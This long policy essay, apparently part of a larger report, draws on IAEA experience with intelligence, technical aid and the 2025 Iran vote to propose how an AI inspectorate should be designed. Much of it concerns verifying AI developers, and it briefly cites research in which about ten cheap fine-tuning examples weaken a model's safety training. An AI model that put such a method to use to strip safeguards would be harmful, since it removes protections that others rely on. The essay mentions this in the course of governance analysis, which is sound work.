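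Between them, the two files suggest a procedure for an AI inspectorate:

1. Record who supplied each item, how they got it, and whether other suppliers' versions go back to the same origin. If a supplier refuses to say, inspectors should assume that similar reports share one origin.
2. Test the original for authenticity in its own language and format, against genuine material from the same office or company. A separate team should make the best case that it is false.
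3. Corroborate the incriminating part with evidence that the inspectorate has gathered itself.
4. Show the accused state enough to answer, and give it time to do so before reporting a finding.
5. Give a confidence level for each claim, and identify every claim that rests on intelligence alone.

The IAEA already does much of this. It falls short mainly on the fourth step, because suppliers can forbid it to share their intelligence. An AI inspectorate could decide in advance to exclude undisclosed material from its findings. A supplier might then provide a second version with the names and technical sources removed. If the supplier refuses, the inspectorate could still use the original tip to decide where to look.

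The fifth step would have improved the 2011 report. "Overall, credible" is a fair summary of a large file, but readers can't tell from it which claims might be wrong. A government deciding how to vote needs to know whether the inspectorate is almost certain about an undeclared training run or only suspects one.

### When information leaks the other way

Governments also want to know what inspectors have seen, sometimes in order to attack it. UNSCOM's links with American intelligence had made the fear of this credible in the 1990s. The IAEA's 2011 report carelessly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of Iran's suspected weapons work and described where he had moved his office that February. Assassins killed him near Tehran in 2020, and Iran blamed Israel.

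The report probably did not help the killers, because the information about his office had come from a member state's intelligence and was nine years old by then. But the detail added nothing to the agency's finding, and publishing it made the agency look like a participant. Critics also object, for example in the TRT World Research Centre's *The Watchdog on a Leash*, that Israel and the United States used IAEA reports to justify bombing Iran in June 2025. Secrecy could not have prevented that, since the attackers needed only the published conclusions.

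The IAEA keeps safeguards data on a separate network, gives staff access only to what their work requires, and binds them to secrecy even after they leave. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they do not cover the reports the secretariat sends to governments. The 2014 document describing the precautions was labelled "For official use only", and a law blog had posted it by the following month.

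An AI inspectorate would hold equally dangerous information. A plan of a data centre's power supply and cooling would help a saboteur, and a diagram of its network would help a hacker steal the model. Inspectors should leave raw measurements at the site where possible, delete copies on a fixed schedule, and tell the board whether a declaration is correct without giving it the layout. As at UNMOVIC, governments that supply intelligence should get none in return, including early private reports of what a visit found. Otherwise, a government could use tips to get inspectors to collect information for it.

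### Where an AI inspectorate could look for itself

Most tips about hidden data centres or undeclared training runs would come from American or Chinese intelligence services, usually about each other's country. Forgery would also be easier than in 2003. One forged letter in the Iraq file was dated 2000 but carried the name of a minister who had left office in 1989. A current language model would not make that mistake, and a training log is easy to fake because it is a text file. The inspectorate would have to rely less on spotting mistakes and more on sources that neither power controls.

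The IAEA buys commercial satellite images from about 20 providers. When Iran used an aerial photograph to dispute the agency's images of Parchin in 2015, the agency obtained new images from different sources, and these supported its view. Large data centres should be easier to find than a small laboratory, because they need substations, cooling equipment and months of construction. But images would not show what the chips inside were computing, and a developer could spread the work over many ordinary-looking buildings. The inspectorate should buy images from companies in several countries, since a government can order its own companies to withhold them.

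Chip sales records would allow something like the IAEA's nuclear accounting. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a country received 1,000,000 advanced chips, and its data centres declare 940,000. If normal failures and scrapping explain 30,000 of the missing chips, the inspectorate has to find the other 30,000, enough to fill a sizeable data centre. The main weakness is that chip companies are mostly subject to the governments under inspection, and smugglers don't disclose their sales. Suppliers of memory and chip-making machines could provide a partial check, because several important ones are in third countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands. The IAEA receives about 150 reports a year of refused attempts to buy nuclear-related goods, and reports of refused chip orders would be similarly useful.

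The IAEA's internal open-source database collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a public version for AI that would include model releases, patents and shipping information on hardware. Krawec considers it one of the IAEA tools most feasible to copy, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. They could start before a treaty exists, giving the inspectorate a record to compare with the first declarations. A public database would also be an obvious place to plant false stories, so its entries would need the same checks as intelligence.

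Whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't see, such as whether a company has hidden a training run from its own safety staff. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers with exposing the country's secret nuclear programme before inspectors arrived. An AI treaty could require members to protect anyone who reports to the inspectorate, including from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. But an intelligence service could hide its role by passing a tip through a supposed whistleblower, so the inspectorate would need to know its informants' identities even if nobody else did.

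American companies work under a freer press than Chinese companies, and their employees probably take smaller risks when they speak out. An inspectorate that relied heavily on open sources and whistleblowers might therefore collect far more evidence against the United States than against China simply because the United States is more open, and Washington would have a fair complaint. Satellite images and chip records are less affected by this difference, which is a good reason to fund them first.

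### Would the inspectorate be blind?

An AI inspectorate should accept intelligence from any state as a reason to investigate, but should never base a finding of non-compliance on intelligence alone. One objection is that an inspectorate following this rule would miss serious violations. Iran declared its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow only after the IAEA had learned of them from other sources. Intelligence services have more money and better satellites than any inspectorate will have. They can also intercept messages and recruit spies, which an inspectorate should not do.

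That is a strong argument against refusing intelligence, but under this rule the inspectorate could still accept it, as long as someone from the inspectorate confirmed the claim. The harder problem is that intelligence services may share less if the accused state gets to see a version of the evidence, and some tips would never arrive. The inspectorate would have to accept this loss, because otherwise the United States or China would be asked to accept a verdict based on its rival's secret file, and neither is likely to do so.

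False tips can also do harm. Baute recalled that intelligence led his teams to many irrelevant sites in Iraq, which caused few problems because they could go anywhere and an empty site was a useful result. A pointless visit to an AI company, however, would disrupt its work and expose its secrets. Regular random inspections would help because a visit would no longer signal an accusation, and they would also cover places that no government had an interest in reporting. The inspectorate could publish how many tips it received about each country and how many proved correct. Members could then see whether the tips were lopsided, though not what a friendly intelligence service had left out.

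The rule is weakest where a host blocks access. A state could strip a building before inspectors arrived, as Iran appears to have done at Parchin, and then point out that the inspectorate has no evidence of its own. The treaty should therefore make it a violation in itself to refuse entry or to alter a site after an inspection request. The inspectorate could prove that with dated satellite images, without deciding whether the original tip was true.

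## Help and inspection in one agency: the technical cooperation programme

According to Hibbs, the great majority of IAEA members belong mainly for technical cooperation, the help they get with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. An agency that helps the same governments it inspects has an obvious conflict of interest. But the IAEA has 180 members, and an AI inspectorate that offered only inspections would probably attract far fewer.

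### The bargain of 1957

People usually describe the IAEA's founding bargain as countries accepting inspection in return for nuclear technology. Under Article II of its Statute, the agency must promote atomic energy worldwide for "peace, health and prosperity". Members still repeat the phrase in resolutions such as the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Agency’s technical cooperation activities* (2024). The agency must also try to ensure that nobody uses its help to "further any military purpose", and safeguards began largely as a way to check this.

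The bargain is a loose understanding between two groups of states, and a government can receive its benefits without keeping its side. The Statute does not oblige a member to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The NPT introduced that duty in 1970 and also promised its parties access to peaceful nuclear technology. A member can still get help without accepting full inspection. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit of the programme by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, received $24.6 million between them from 1997 to 2007.

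As the NPT multiplied the agency's inspections, richer and poorer members extended this understanding to money by agreeing to link growth in safeguards spending to growth in aid. Some participants considered this a cynical compromise, according to Hibbs. The link was always loose. Between 1970 and 1994 the safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, while the aid fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million, going from four times the size of the safeguards budget to half. The fund's 2026 target is €98 million, or 57% of what the dues provide for verification.

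### From request to radiotherapy machine

If a health ministry wants to open a radiotherapy centre, its government first sends the secretariat a short proposal called a Programme Note. The IAEA asked for these notes by 31 May 2026 for the 2028–2029 programme, and advised governments to plan on roughly the allocation they received in the previous cycle. A project officer and a technical specialist in Vienna then help the ministry develop a full proposal, and the secretariat decides whether to back it. In November a committee of the Board considers the proposals for the next two years, and the Board approves them. The ministry may get equipment, visiting experts, training courses and fellowships for its staff to study abroad.

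The agency's rules let the government that asks for help define that help's "nature, extent and scope". The G-77 and China (2025), the developing countries' caucus, wants the secretariat to restate that principle in every future programme.

Board approval does not guarantee that a project will be funded. Each member has a target share of the Technical Cooperation Fund but may pay less, or nothing. The agency planned the 2026 programme on the assumption that members would pay 94% of the total target, a percentage it calls the rate of attainment, or about €92 million. The Board also approves work that the fund cannot cover, known as "footnote-a/" projects, which then wait for a donor. For 2026, these projects totalled €69.3 million, equal to 71% of the fund's target.

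The programme proposed for 2026–2027 contained 452 projects. The IAEA reported that it helped 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. Much of the help has little to do with nuclear power. The EU (2026) noted that health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security were the largest areas of spending in 2025.

Members have recently paid these voluntary contributions more reliably than their compulsory dues. The rate of attainment was 95% in 2024 and 99.6% in 2025, when nearly a third of the dues were still unpaid at the end of the year. Much of the money came late in the year, as the rate was only about 72% at the end of October. Even with the 95% rate in 2024, only 111 members paid their full share, while 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA.

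Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* explains that since 1997 the agency has taken "due account" of each member's payments when it allocates project money and buys equipment and expert services. This gives even poor recipients a reason to contribute something.

### Aid to states under suspicion

Many governments do not let one body both promote and regulate an industry. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate these roles. The IAEA gains members, projects and prestige as nuclear technology spreads, so critics suspect it is reluctant to find fault with the countries it helps.

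Hibbs thinks the agency promotes nuclear power prudently. Before an IAEA seminar in 2006, an official from an East African state told Hibbs that the country aimed to have a nuclear plant in ten years. After the seminar, the official thought it would take thirty. That is encouraging, but an agency that gives cautious advice about building reactors can still be too lenient with governments that conceal them.

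This harder question arose in 2008, when Syria asked for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States and several other countries said approval would be "wholly inappropriate" until Syria cooperated fully. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei thought it would be inappropriate to block the project over unverified claims. The Board approved the study that November, after the agency promised to monitor it closely. In 2011 the agency concluded that the suspect building had very likely been a reactor.

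ElBaradei had a fair point that a country should not lose its benefits because a rival accuses it. But he was defending Syria's aid while his inspectors were pressing Syria for answers. Critics could think he was being soft on Syria if he supported the project, and Syria could have thought he had judged it before the evidence was in if he opposed it. He would not have faced that choice if a separate agency had handled aid.

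GAO added up the help that went to four countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism from 1997 to 2007:

| Country | Help received |
|---|---|
| Iran | $15.6 million |
| Syria | $14.5 million |
| Cuba | $13.7 million |
| Sudan | $11.9 million |
| Total | $55.7 million |

The list reflects American law, which an international agency has no duty to follow. The sums are also modest. Iran received an average of about $1.4 million a year, while the whole programme spent $93 million in 2007. The kind of help Iran received matters more than the amount. The State Department told Congress in 2007 that three of Iran's projects involved technology for its Bushehr nuclear power plant that responsible supplier countries would have refused to transfer directly.

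The audit's findings on how little outsiders could check are more troubling. Between 1998 and 2006, US laboratories looked for weapons risks in 1,565 proposals, but for 97% of them they had only the title. They still saw some potential risk in 43, and the agency approved 34 of those. The agency's own safeguards staff also review projects, but the agency restricted GAO's access to those reviews. It awarded about 1,600 fellowships each year but did not systematically check whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work.

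None of this proves that the aid helped anyone build a weapon. The State Department told GAO that no project in the four countries had been shown to contribute to a weapons programme, and GAO replied only that nobody could be fully confident of that. In testimony two years later, GAO was still urging the reforms it had proposed in 2009. The IAEA could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its project reviews with the sensitive details removed.

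### Cutting off Iran

After the Board's finding against Iran in September 2005, Iran's projects continued without general restrictions for 17 months. The agency did turn down one request in 2006, for help with a heavy-water reactor near Arak. Iran said the reactor would produce medical isotopes, while the United States and others feared it would produce plutonium for weapons.

Broader restrictions came only in February 2007, after Security Council Resolution 1737 had limited the agency's help to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for light-water reactors such as Bushehr. In March the Board fully or partly suspended 22 of the 55 projects that involved Iran.

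IAEA officials told GAO that the secretariat could not have acted sooner, because it has no power to restrict a member's aid, even after a finding against that member. The Board has that power, but it left the decision to the Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes.

The cut did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. A country with its own nuclear industry can do without $1.4 million a year in aid. Cutting aid can also backfire. In June 1994 the Board suspended non-medical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspectors, and three days later North Korea announced it was leaving the agency.

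Governments have also used aid as a political weapon. The General Conference suspended aid to Israel in 1981 because Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq. The United States has withheld its share of the cost of projects in Cuba and, at times, in Iran, Libya and the Palestinian territories. Iran (2026) says that for decades sanctions have kept it from benefiting fully from the agency's assistance. The G-77 and China (2026) insist that aid "should not be subject to any form of conditionality". They also complain that some members refuse visas to trainees and experts from developing countries, which lets one government obstruct a project that the Board has approved.

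### Why developing states defend the programme

The G-77 and China call the transfer of nuclear technology the agency's "main statutory function". That view makes sense for a country with a few hospital radiation sources and no reactor, though an American diplomat might think it misreads the IAEA's purpose. Without the aid, such a country would mainly be paying dues to an inspectorate whose largest funders have nuclear weapons. It would still gain some security from knowing that its neighbours were not building bombs, but it would have that benefit even if it didn't join.

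The best evidence for this view comes from the US State Department. When GAO asked Congress to consider withholding money for projects in the four listed countries, the department strongly opposed the idea, arguing in part that paying in full helps maintain international support for the agency, including for safeguards. In effect, the largest donor was saying that it funds aid partly to keep other countries' support for inspections.

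Developing states also object that members must pay for safeguards but may choose whether to pay for aid. For years they have asked for aid resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". Recent attainment rates suggest that the fund is fairly predictable, but they don't show that it is sufficient, because members negotiate the target and can meet it in full while hundreds of approved activities go unfunded.

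Aid is also only partly funded by voluntary contributions. The dues pay for the staff who manage the aid programme, for work on nuclear energy and for laboratories that serve farming, health and the environment. Together these programmes receive €127.3 million of the 2026 operating budget, or 29%, compared with 39% for verification. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the balance between promotional work and the rest is usually the main dispute in budget talks.

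Technical cooperation aid has done less for the poorest countries than speeches about it suggest. Hibbs writes that most of the aid goes to states that are already moderately developed. GAO found that 13 high-income countries received aid in 2007 and that the IAEA had no policy for when a country should stop receiving it.

Aid has not led to deeper inspection either. In 2007, the programme spent $43.2 million, almost half its total, on states and territories without an additional protocol in force. An additional protocol is the agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The programme may help explain why 20 countries joined the agency in the past decade, but they did not have to accept the strictest inspections to benefit from it.

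### What an AI inspectorate could offer

The obvious equivalents are compute, access to models, training and expertise in AI safety. Compute is scarce in most of the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI processors. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also cites data that put the US share of the world's AI supercomputing performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%.

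Spreading AI capability could increase the risks that inspectors look for, and how much depends on what the agency hands out. Nuclear aid has the same problem, but a radiotherapy machine stays where the agency put it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Gomes reports research in which as few as ten training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to weaken a model's safety training.

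| Benefit | Can the provider withdraw it? | Likely added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training and help for regulators | No | Low, though people who learn to test for dangerous abilities also learn to find them |
| Time on monitored computers | Yes, immediately | Low if the provider can see large or unusual jobs |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Low to moderate, depending on the model's safeguards |
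| Advanced chips | Only with the owner's cooperation | Moderate, because owners can resell or pool them |
| Weights of an unreleased frontier model | No | High |

Gomes argues that refusing access is also dangerous, because people turn to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored machines. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about seven months. The case shows that smugglers can get around the controls, but not that a government with a legitimate supply would stop looking for an illegitimate one. The buyers who most want to avoid oversight would also be the last to accept monitored computers. His argument is more convincing for ordinary users, such as a university that would willingly use a logged machine to adapt a model to a local language.

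An AI aid fund the size of the IAEA's, €98 million a year, would hardly change the risk from large training runs. If chips rented for €2 an hour, the fund could keep about 5,600 running all year. Shared equally among 122 developing members, that would be about 46 chips each, enough to be useful for research and public services but far fewer than the tens of thousands that a frontier training run needs. The danger would come from giving away the weights of a model that others had already trained.

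Forty-six chips might not win much loyalty either. American and Chinese companies could offer a government far more, and their own governments might encourage them to do so before an important vote. The price of using a given standard of model has also fallen more than 280-fold in two years, on one measure that Gomes cites, so access alone may soon be worth little. Help that the market does not supply would keep its value longer: independent advice on which systems are safe to buy, people who can test them, and computing time that does not depend on a foreign patron.

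### One agency or two

A single AI agency could have the same staff provide technical help and carry out inspections. People who help a ministry build a computing centre would know it well and could notice if its purpose changed. But the ministry would know this too and would treat every adviser as a possible informer, as most governments readily would after UNSCOM. That suspicion would damage both the aid and the inspections.

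The IAEA runs technical cooperation and inspection in separate departments with separate budget lines, which protects the inspectors from day-to-day pressure. Keeping both in one agency is cheaper than having two and lets rich and poor members settle both budgets in one negotiation. However, the departments share a Director General and a Board, so a serious conflict between the two tasks goes to the same people, as it did with Syria.

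An AI inspectorate that also provided aid would have a further conflict of interest involving its suppliers. The main recipients of nuclear aid are rarely the countries with the most to inspect, and this would be even more true of AI. But most of the compute and many of the models given as aid would come from the American and Chinese companies under inspection. If the inspectorate found that one of them had broken the rules, it might have to stop using that company's services, and dozens of members could lose their computing time. Those members would then have a reason to vote against the finding.

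Two agencies under one treaty would avoid most of these problems. The inspectorate would have no suppliers to protect, and the only assistance it would provide is training for inspectors and for the officials who read its reports. An aid agency with its own head and board would provide the rest. But donors could fund the inspectorate and underfund the aid agency, which developing states already suspect rich countries of wanting to do.

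The treaty should therefore create both bodies on the same day and fund them through one compulsory bill, with perhaps one euro going to aid for every two spent on inspection. If the inspection budget matched the IAEA's verification budget, aid would receive about €86 million a year. If the treaty capped the United States and China at 15% of the bill each, each would pay about €13 million of that, a tiny fraction of what their companies spend on data centres. Donors could add more, but developing states would not depend on donations for the core of the programme.

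A formal finding of non-compliance should suspend a state's access to computing time and models without a separate vote, but not its safety help. This would spare the aid agency a delay like the IAEA's 17 months of indecision over Iran. But the penalty would affect only countries that receive aid, which is unfair if the most likely violators are the donors. The treaty could partly correct this by barring companies from selling to the aid agency while their home state is in violation, with other suppliers ready to take over.

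Automatic penalties may make a board more reluctant to find a violation. A government might accept that its neighbour broke a reporting rule but balk at shutting down the computers that the neighbour's universities use. The treaty could limit automatic suspension to serious violations, but the board would then argue about which violations were serious.

The larger objection to two agencies is that a formal link between their funding may fail in practice. A legislature that dislikes foreign aid could pay the inspection part of the bill and refuse the rest, as the US Congress has done with particular UN programmes. The inspectorate should count any partial payment towards both parts in proportion, so that a state that withholds a third of its bill also falls behind on its inspection dues. This would put some of the inspectorate's income at risk to protect the aid. Developing states would have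 good reason to doubt the bargain if the richer members refused to take that risk.

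## Who judges: the June 2025 vote on Iran and the strikes that followed

Even an inspectorate with honest staff and sound evidence needs someone to decide whether a state has broken the rules. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors decides by vote. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and Iran blamed the agency.

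### From the report to the war

In November 2024 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear work, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Iran had then kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at a fourth site, Turquzabad, until 2018, and the agency did not know where these items had gone. But it had found no credible indications that Iran was still running such a programme.

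The United States, Britain, France and Germany put a resolution to the Board. Its main finding, quoted in Iran International's *IAEA board passes resolution saying Iran is in nuclear breach* (2025), was that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites constituted non-compliance. Nineteen members voted for it, three voted against and 11 abstained. Space War reported that Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they were behind on their dues. China opposed the resolution, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Permanent Representative of China to the IAEA Ambassador Li Song* (2025) gives the same figures.

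Thirteen of the 19 votes in favour came from NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The other six came from Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Georgia, Morocco and Ukraine. Only Burkina Faso joined Russia and China in voting against. India, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Indonesia, all large developing countries, abstained.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, which Iran had declared to them only the day before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left on 4 July. The new law, described in the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, banned new cameras, access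 for inspectors and reporting.

That September, Iran and the agency agreed in principle to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement in November 2025 after the Board passed another resolution, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. Both wars began while Washington and Tehran were negotiating, as Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* pointed out.

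By late 2026 inspectors could visit only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. They had not seen Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, since before the first war, although agency guidelines call for monthly checks. They did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the Board's November meeting, the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

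The inspectors could have been right about the sites even if the Board timed its vote for political reasons, and neither point settles whether the agency is to blame for the bombing. Iran's critics and defenders tend to argue about all three questions at once.

### Whether the report was accurate

Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna defended the country in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the agency sent to all members on 3 June. Iran objected that the accusations came from Israel, its "staunch enemy", and that the Board had closed the issue of past weapons work in December 2015. It blamed saboteurs for the uranium particles and complained that the agency had published several claims without first raising them with Iran.

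The inspectors' own samples weaken the objection about Israel. Intelligence may have led inspectors to the sites, but the samples they took in 2019 and 2020 contained man-made uranium at three of the sites. Somebody could in principle have planted it, but in June 2025 Iran was still saying that it might supply documents about the alleged sabotage "in due course". On the closed file, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* argues that the Board ended an inquiry into weapons work but did not release Iran from accounting for its nuclear material.

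Iran's complaint about procedure is stronger. It listed agency claims that it said it was seeing for the first time, including that Varamin had held cylinders of uranium gas and that particles at Turquzabad matched material from a Tehran laboratory. If even some of these claims were new to Iran, the agency should have asked about them before publishing.

Outside experts who wanted opposite policies agreed on the facts. The Arms Control Association urged the Board not to censure Iran during the talks, yet called the evidence of violations "clear, compelling". Albright and colleagues wanted Iran referred to the Security Council and thought the agency had been too lenient because it left out other sites from the old weapons programme. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence think tank, had previously criticised Grossi as too outspoken. In *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for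 IAEA Credibility*, she still found the charge that the agency's conclusions were politically driven unconvincing, since the same concerns had come up under several Directors General. These experts all work in the United States or Britain, but China's ambassador, in his ministry's summary, also did not dispute the findings when he argued for diplomacy.

The report mixed measurement with opinion. It called Iran's cooperation "less than satisfactory" and its stock of 60% uranium a "serious concern", though it acknowledged that enrichment under safeguards is not in itself prohibited. Iran replied that the Director General has no right to call a lawful activity a concern. A nuclear inspector can reasonably be expected to comment on near-weapons-grade uranium, but such remarks belong in a separate section, so that a government can accept the measurements without endorsing the commentary.

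### Whether the timing was political

Iran's supporters note that the vote fell on the last day of President Trump's 60-day ultimatum for a nuclear deal. Abbasi (2025) treated the timing as deliberate, but it was probably routine, since the Board meets every quarter and had also censured Iran in June 2024.

The Board's timing was a political choice. The failures cited in the resolution went back to 2019, so the Board had no technical need to find Iran non-compliant that week. Diplomats told AFP that the resolution was meant to increase pressure on Tehran. The Arms Control Association had warned that Iran would probably respond by cutting cooperation or expanding its nuclear work, and that escalation could end the negotiations. Dolzikova, who defended the report, conceded that complaints of politicization at the Board "may technically hold some water".

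However, the Board would also have been acting politically if it had held back a finding to protect the talks. As long as governments can choose when to declare a breach, either declaring it or delaying will look like bargaining.

### Whether the agency is answerable for the bombing

US Vice President JD Vance used the finding to argue for military action. On 17 June he posted that the IAEA, "hardly a rightwing organization", had found Iran in violation, according to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility*. Alhurra's *The IAEA Doesn't Trust Tehran. Should the Rest of the World?* reported that Israel also referred to the resolution, although Dolzikova notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for striking.

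Grossi answered that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports, according to Okaz. He also said inspectors had found no evidence of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson replied, "This is too late, Mr. Grossi," in a post that The Jerusalem Post quoted.

Responsibility for the attack lies with the governments that ordered it. The Board had found that Iran was withholding answers, mostly about work from two decades earlier, but it had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and it had not authorised anyone to use force. Still, the agency could have made its findings harder to misuse. In its 31 May report, it said it saw no sign of a current programme. However, on 9 June Grossi stressed that he could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, according to Global Issues' *Lack of cooperation from Iran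 hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025). Both statements were true, but the second was much more useful to someone planning an attack.

Clearer wording would probably not have prevented the June 2025 war. Public TV reported that Grossi repeated the reassuring half of the message in March 2026, days into the second war, with no visible effect on the fighting. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), Brundage concluded that the strikes went ahead even though the IAEA had access and credibility and hardly anyone doubted its main findings.

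Iran made a more serious accusation in November 2025. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said only the IAEA had information about the location of the first site hit, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025). A leak by the agency would be worse than anything in the report, but Israel had other ways of finding out, having taken Iran's nuclear archive from Tehran in 2018.

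Iran also says that the agency condemned Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants more strongly than Israeli attacks on Iranian ones. The agency says it condemned both equally, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). Dolzikova notes that Grossi has refused to blame Russia directly, to Ukraine's exasperation. The General Conference, which is made up of governments, did pass a resolution in 2023 calling out Russian military activity at Ukraine's nuclear facilities.

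An AI inspectorate would hold a list of the world's largest data centres, which an attacker could use as a list of targets. Dolzikova suggests special legal protection for nuclear sites under safeguards, though she notes that this would limit the use of force against an imminent threat. An AI treaty should prohibit attacks on any declared site, and each finding of a breach should include a statement that it does not authorise force. A determined attacker would ignore both, but the United States and China have many data centres to lose, so they have more reason to respect such a ban than Israel had in Iran.

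### Inspectors for some

Iran has to let the IAEA verify all its nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspection only of particular items, as UN Geneva (2025) explained. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements, under which each lists the facilities that inspectors may choose from. In June 2025, Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and the United States, a recognised nuclear-weapon state, bombed sites that Iran, a member of the treaty, had opened to inspectors. TRT World Research Centre reports that many non-Western diplomats speak of a "compliance trap", in which states that join the treaty face stricter duties than those that stay out.

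Iran's own figures show how uneven inspection is. In 2024 the agency carried out 682 inspections in the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no additional protocol in force. Iran had 21 of that group's 100 safeguarded facilities but received 493 of the inspections, or 72%. There was a good technical reason, since Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state enriching uranium to 60%. Iran's complaint of unequal treatment is harder to answer when the comparison is with Israel, whose Dimona reactor gets no inspections.

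The treaty's unequal duties make other governments less willing to stand behind a finding, even though the inequality does not make the finding false and Iran accepted its duties when it joined. The treaty is also under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, amid disputes over Iran and North Korea, according to Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026).

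### The power to answer back

A team at a 2026 Apart Research hackathon on AI safety in the Global South tested whether this imbalance is typical. It took 128 arms-control agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and coded each for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties tended to have strong inspections and heavy obligations, while those with many members offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

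The coding was done quickly, and it can record that an appeal procedure exists without showing whether anyone could win by using it. It also doesn't show which states bear the duties. The NPT looks almost mild when judged by its coded mechanisms, although it exempts the five strongest states from most of its duties. To address this, the team separately asked whether each regime rested on consent and whether a state could bear the consequences of leaving. Both questions require judgement, and another team might have answered them differently.

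Iran's case fits the pattern. The agency's report drew on years of inspections, while Iran could circulate a reply and argue its case to the Board that was about to vote. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state take some disputes to arbitration, but not the Board's findings on whether the agency can rule out diversion.

### Separating the finding from the response

An AI inspectorate should divide the decision into three parts. Inspectors would report what they measured, how sure they are, and what they looked for and did not find. A panel of technical and legal experts would then decide whether those facts show a breach of the treaty. The board would decide only how to respond.

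The IAEA's Board both decides whether a state has broken the rules and chooses the response. It can vote on these separately, and it waited 15 months after finding Iran in breach before referring the case. But because governments make the finding themselves, a government that believed Iran had broken the rules could still abstain to protect the talks, and some of the 11 that abstained may have done so for this reason. If the panel also had to publish its finding within 60 days of receiving the inspectors' report, no government could hold it back as a bargaining chip. If the finding came out during delicate negotiations, the board could still postpone its response.

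The United States and China may refuse to let a panel of experts pronounce them in breach. A finding would embarrass them, but it would carry no penalty until the board voted for one. Keeping the panel's work technical would be harder than in the nuclear case. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and experts disagree about that. The treaty should therefore define most breaches in measurable terms, such as a training run that used more compute than its owner declared, although some dangerous models would then break no rule.

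### A reply and an appeal

The accused state should have 30 days to answer the draft finding before the panel publishes it. Inspectors must secure their samples and logs before the state sees the draft, because a state that knows what inspectors will ask can prepare the site as well as its answers. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask.

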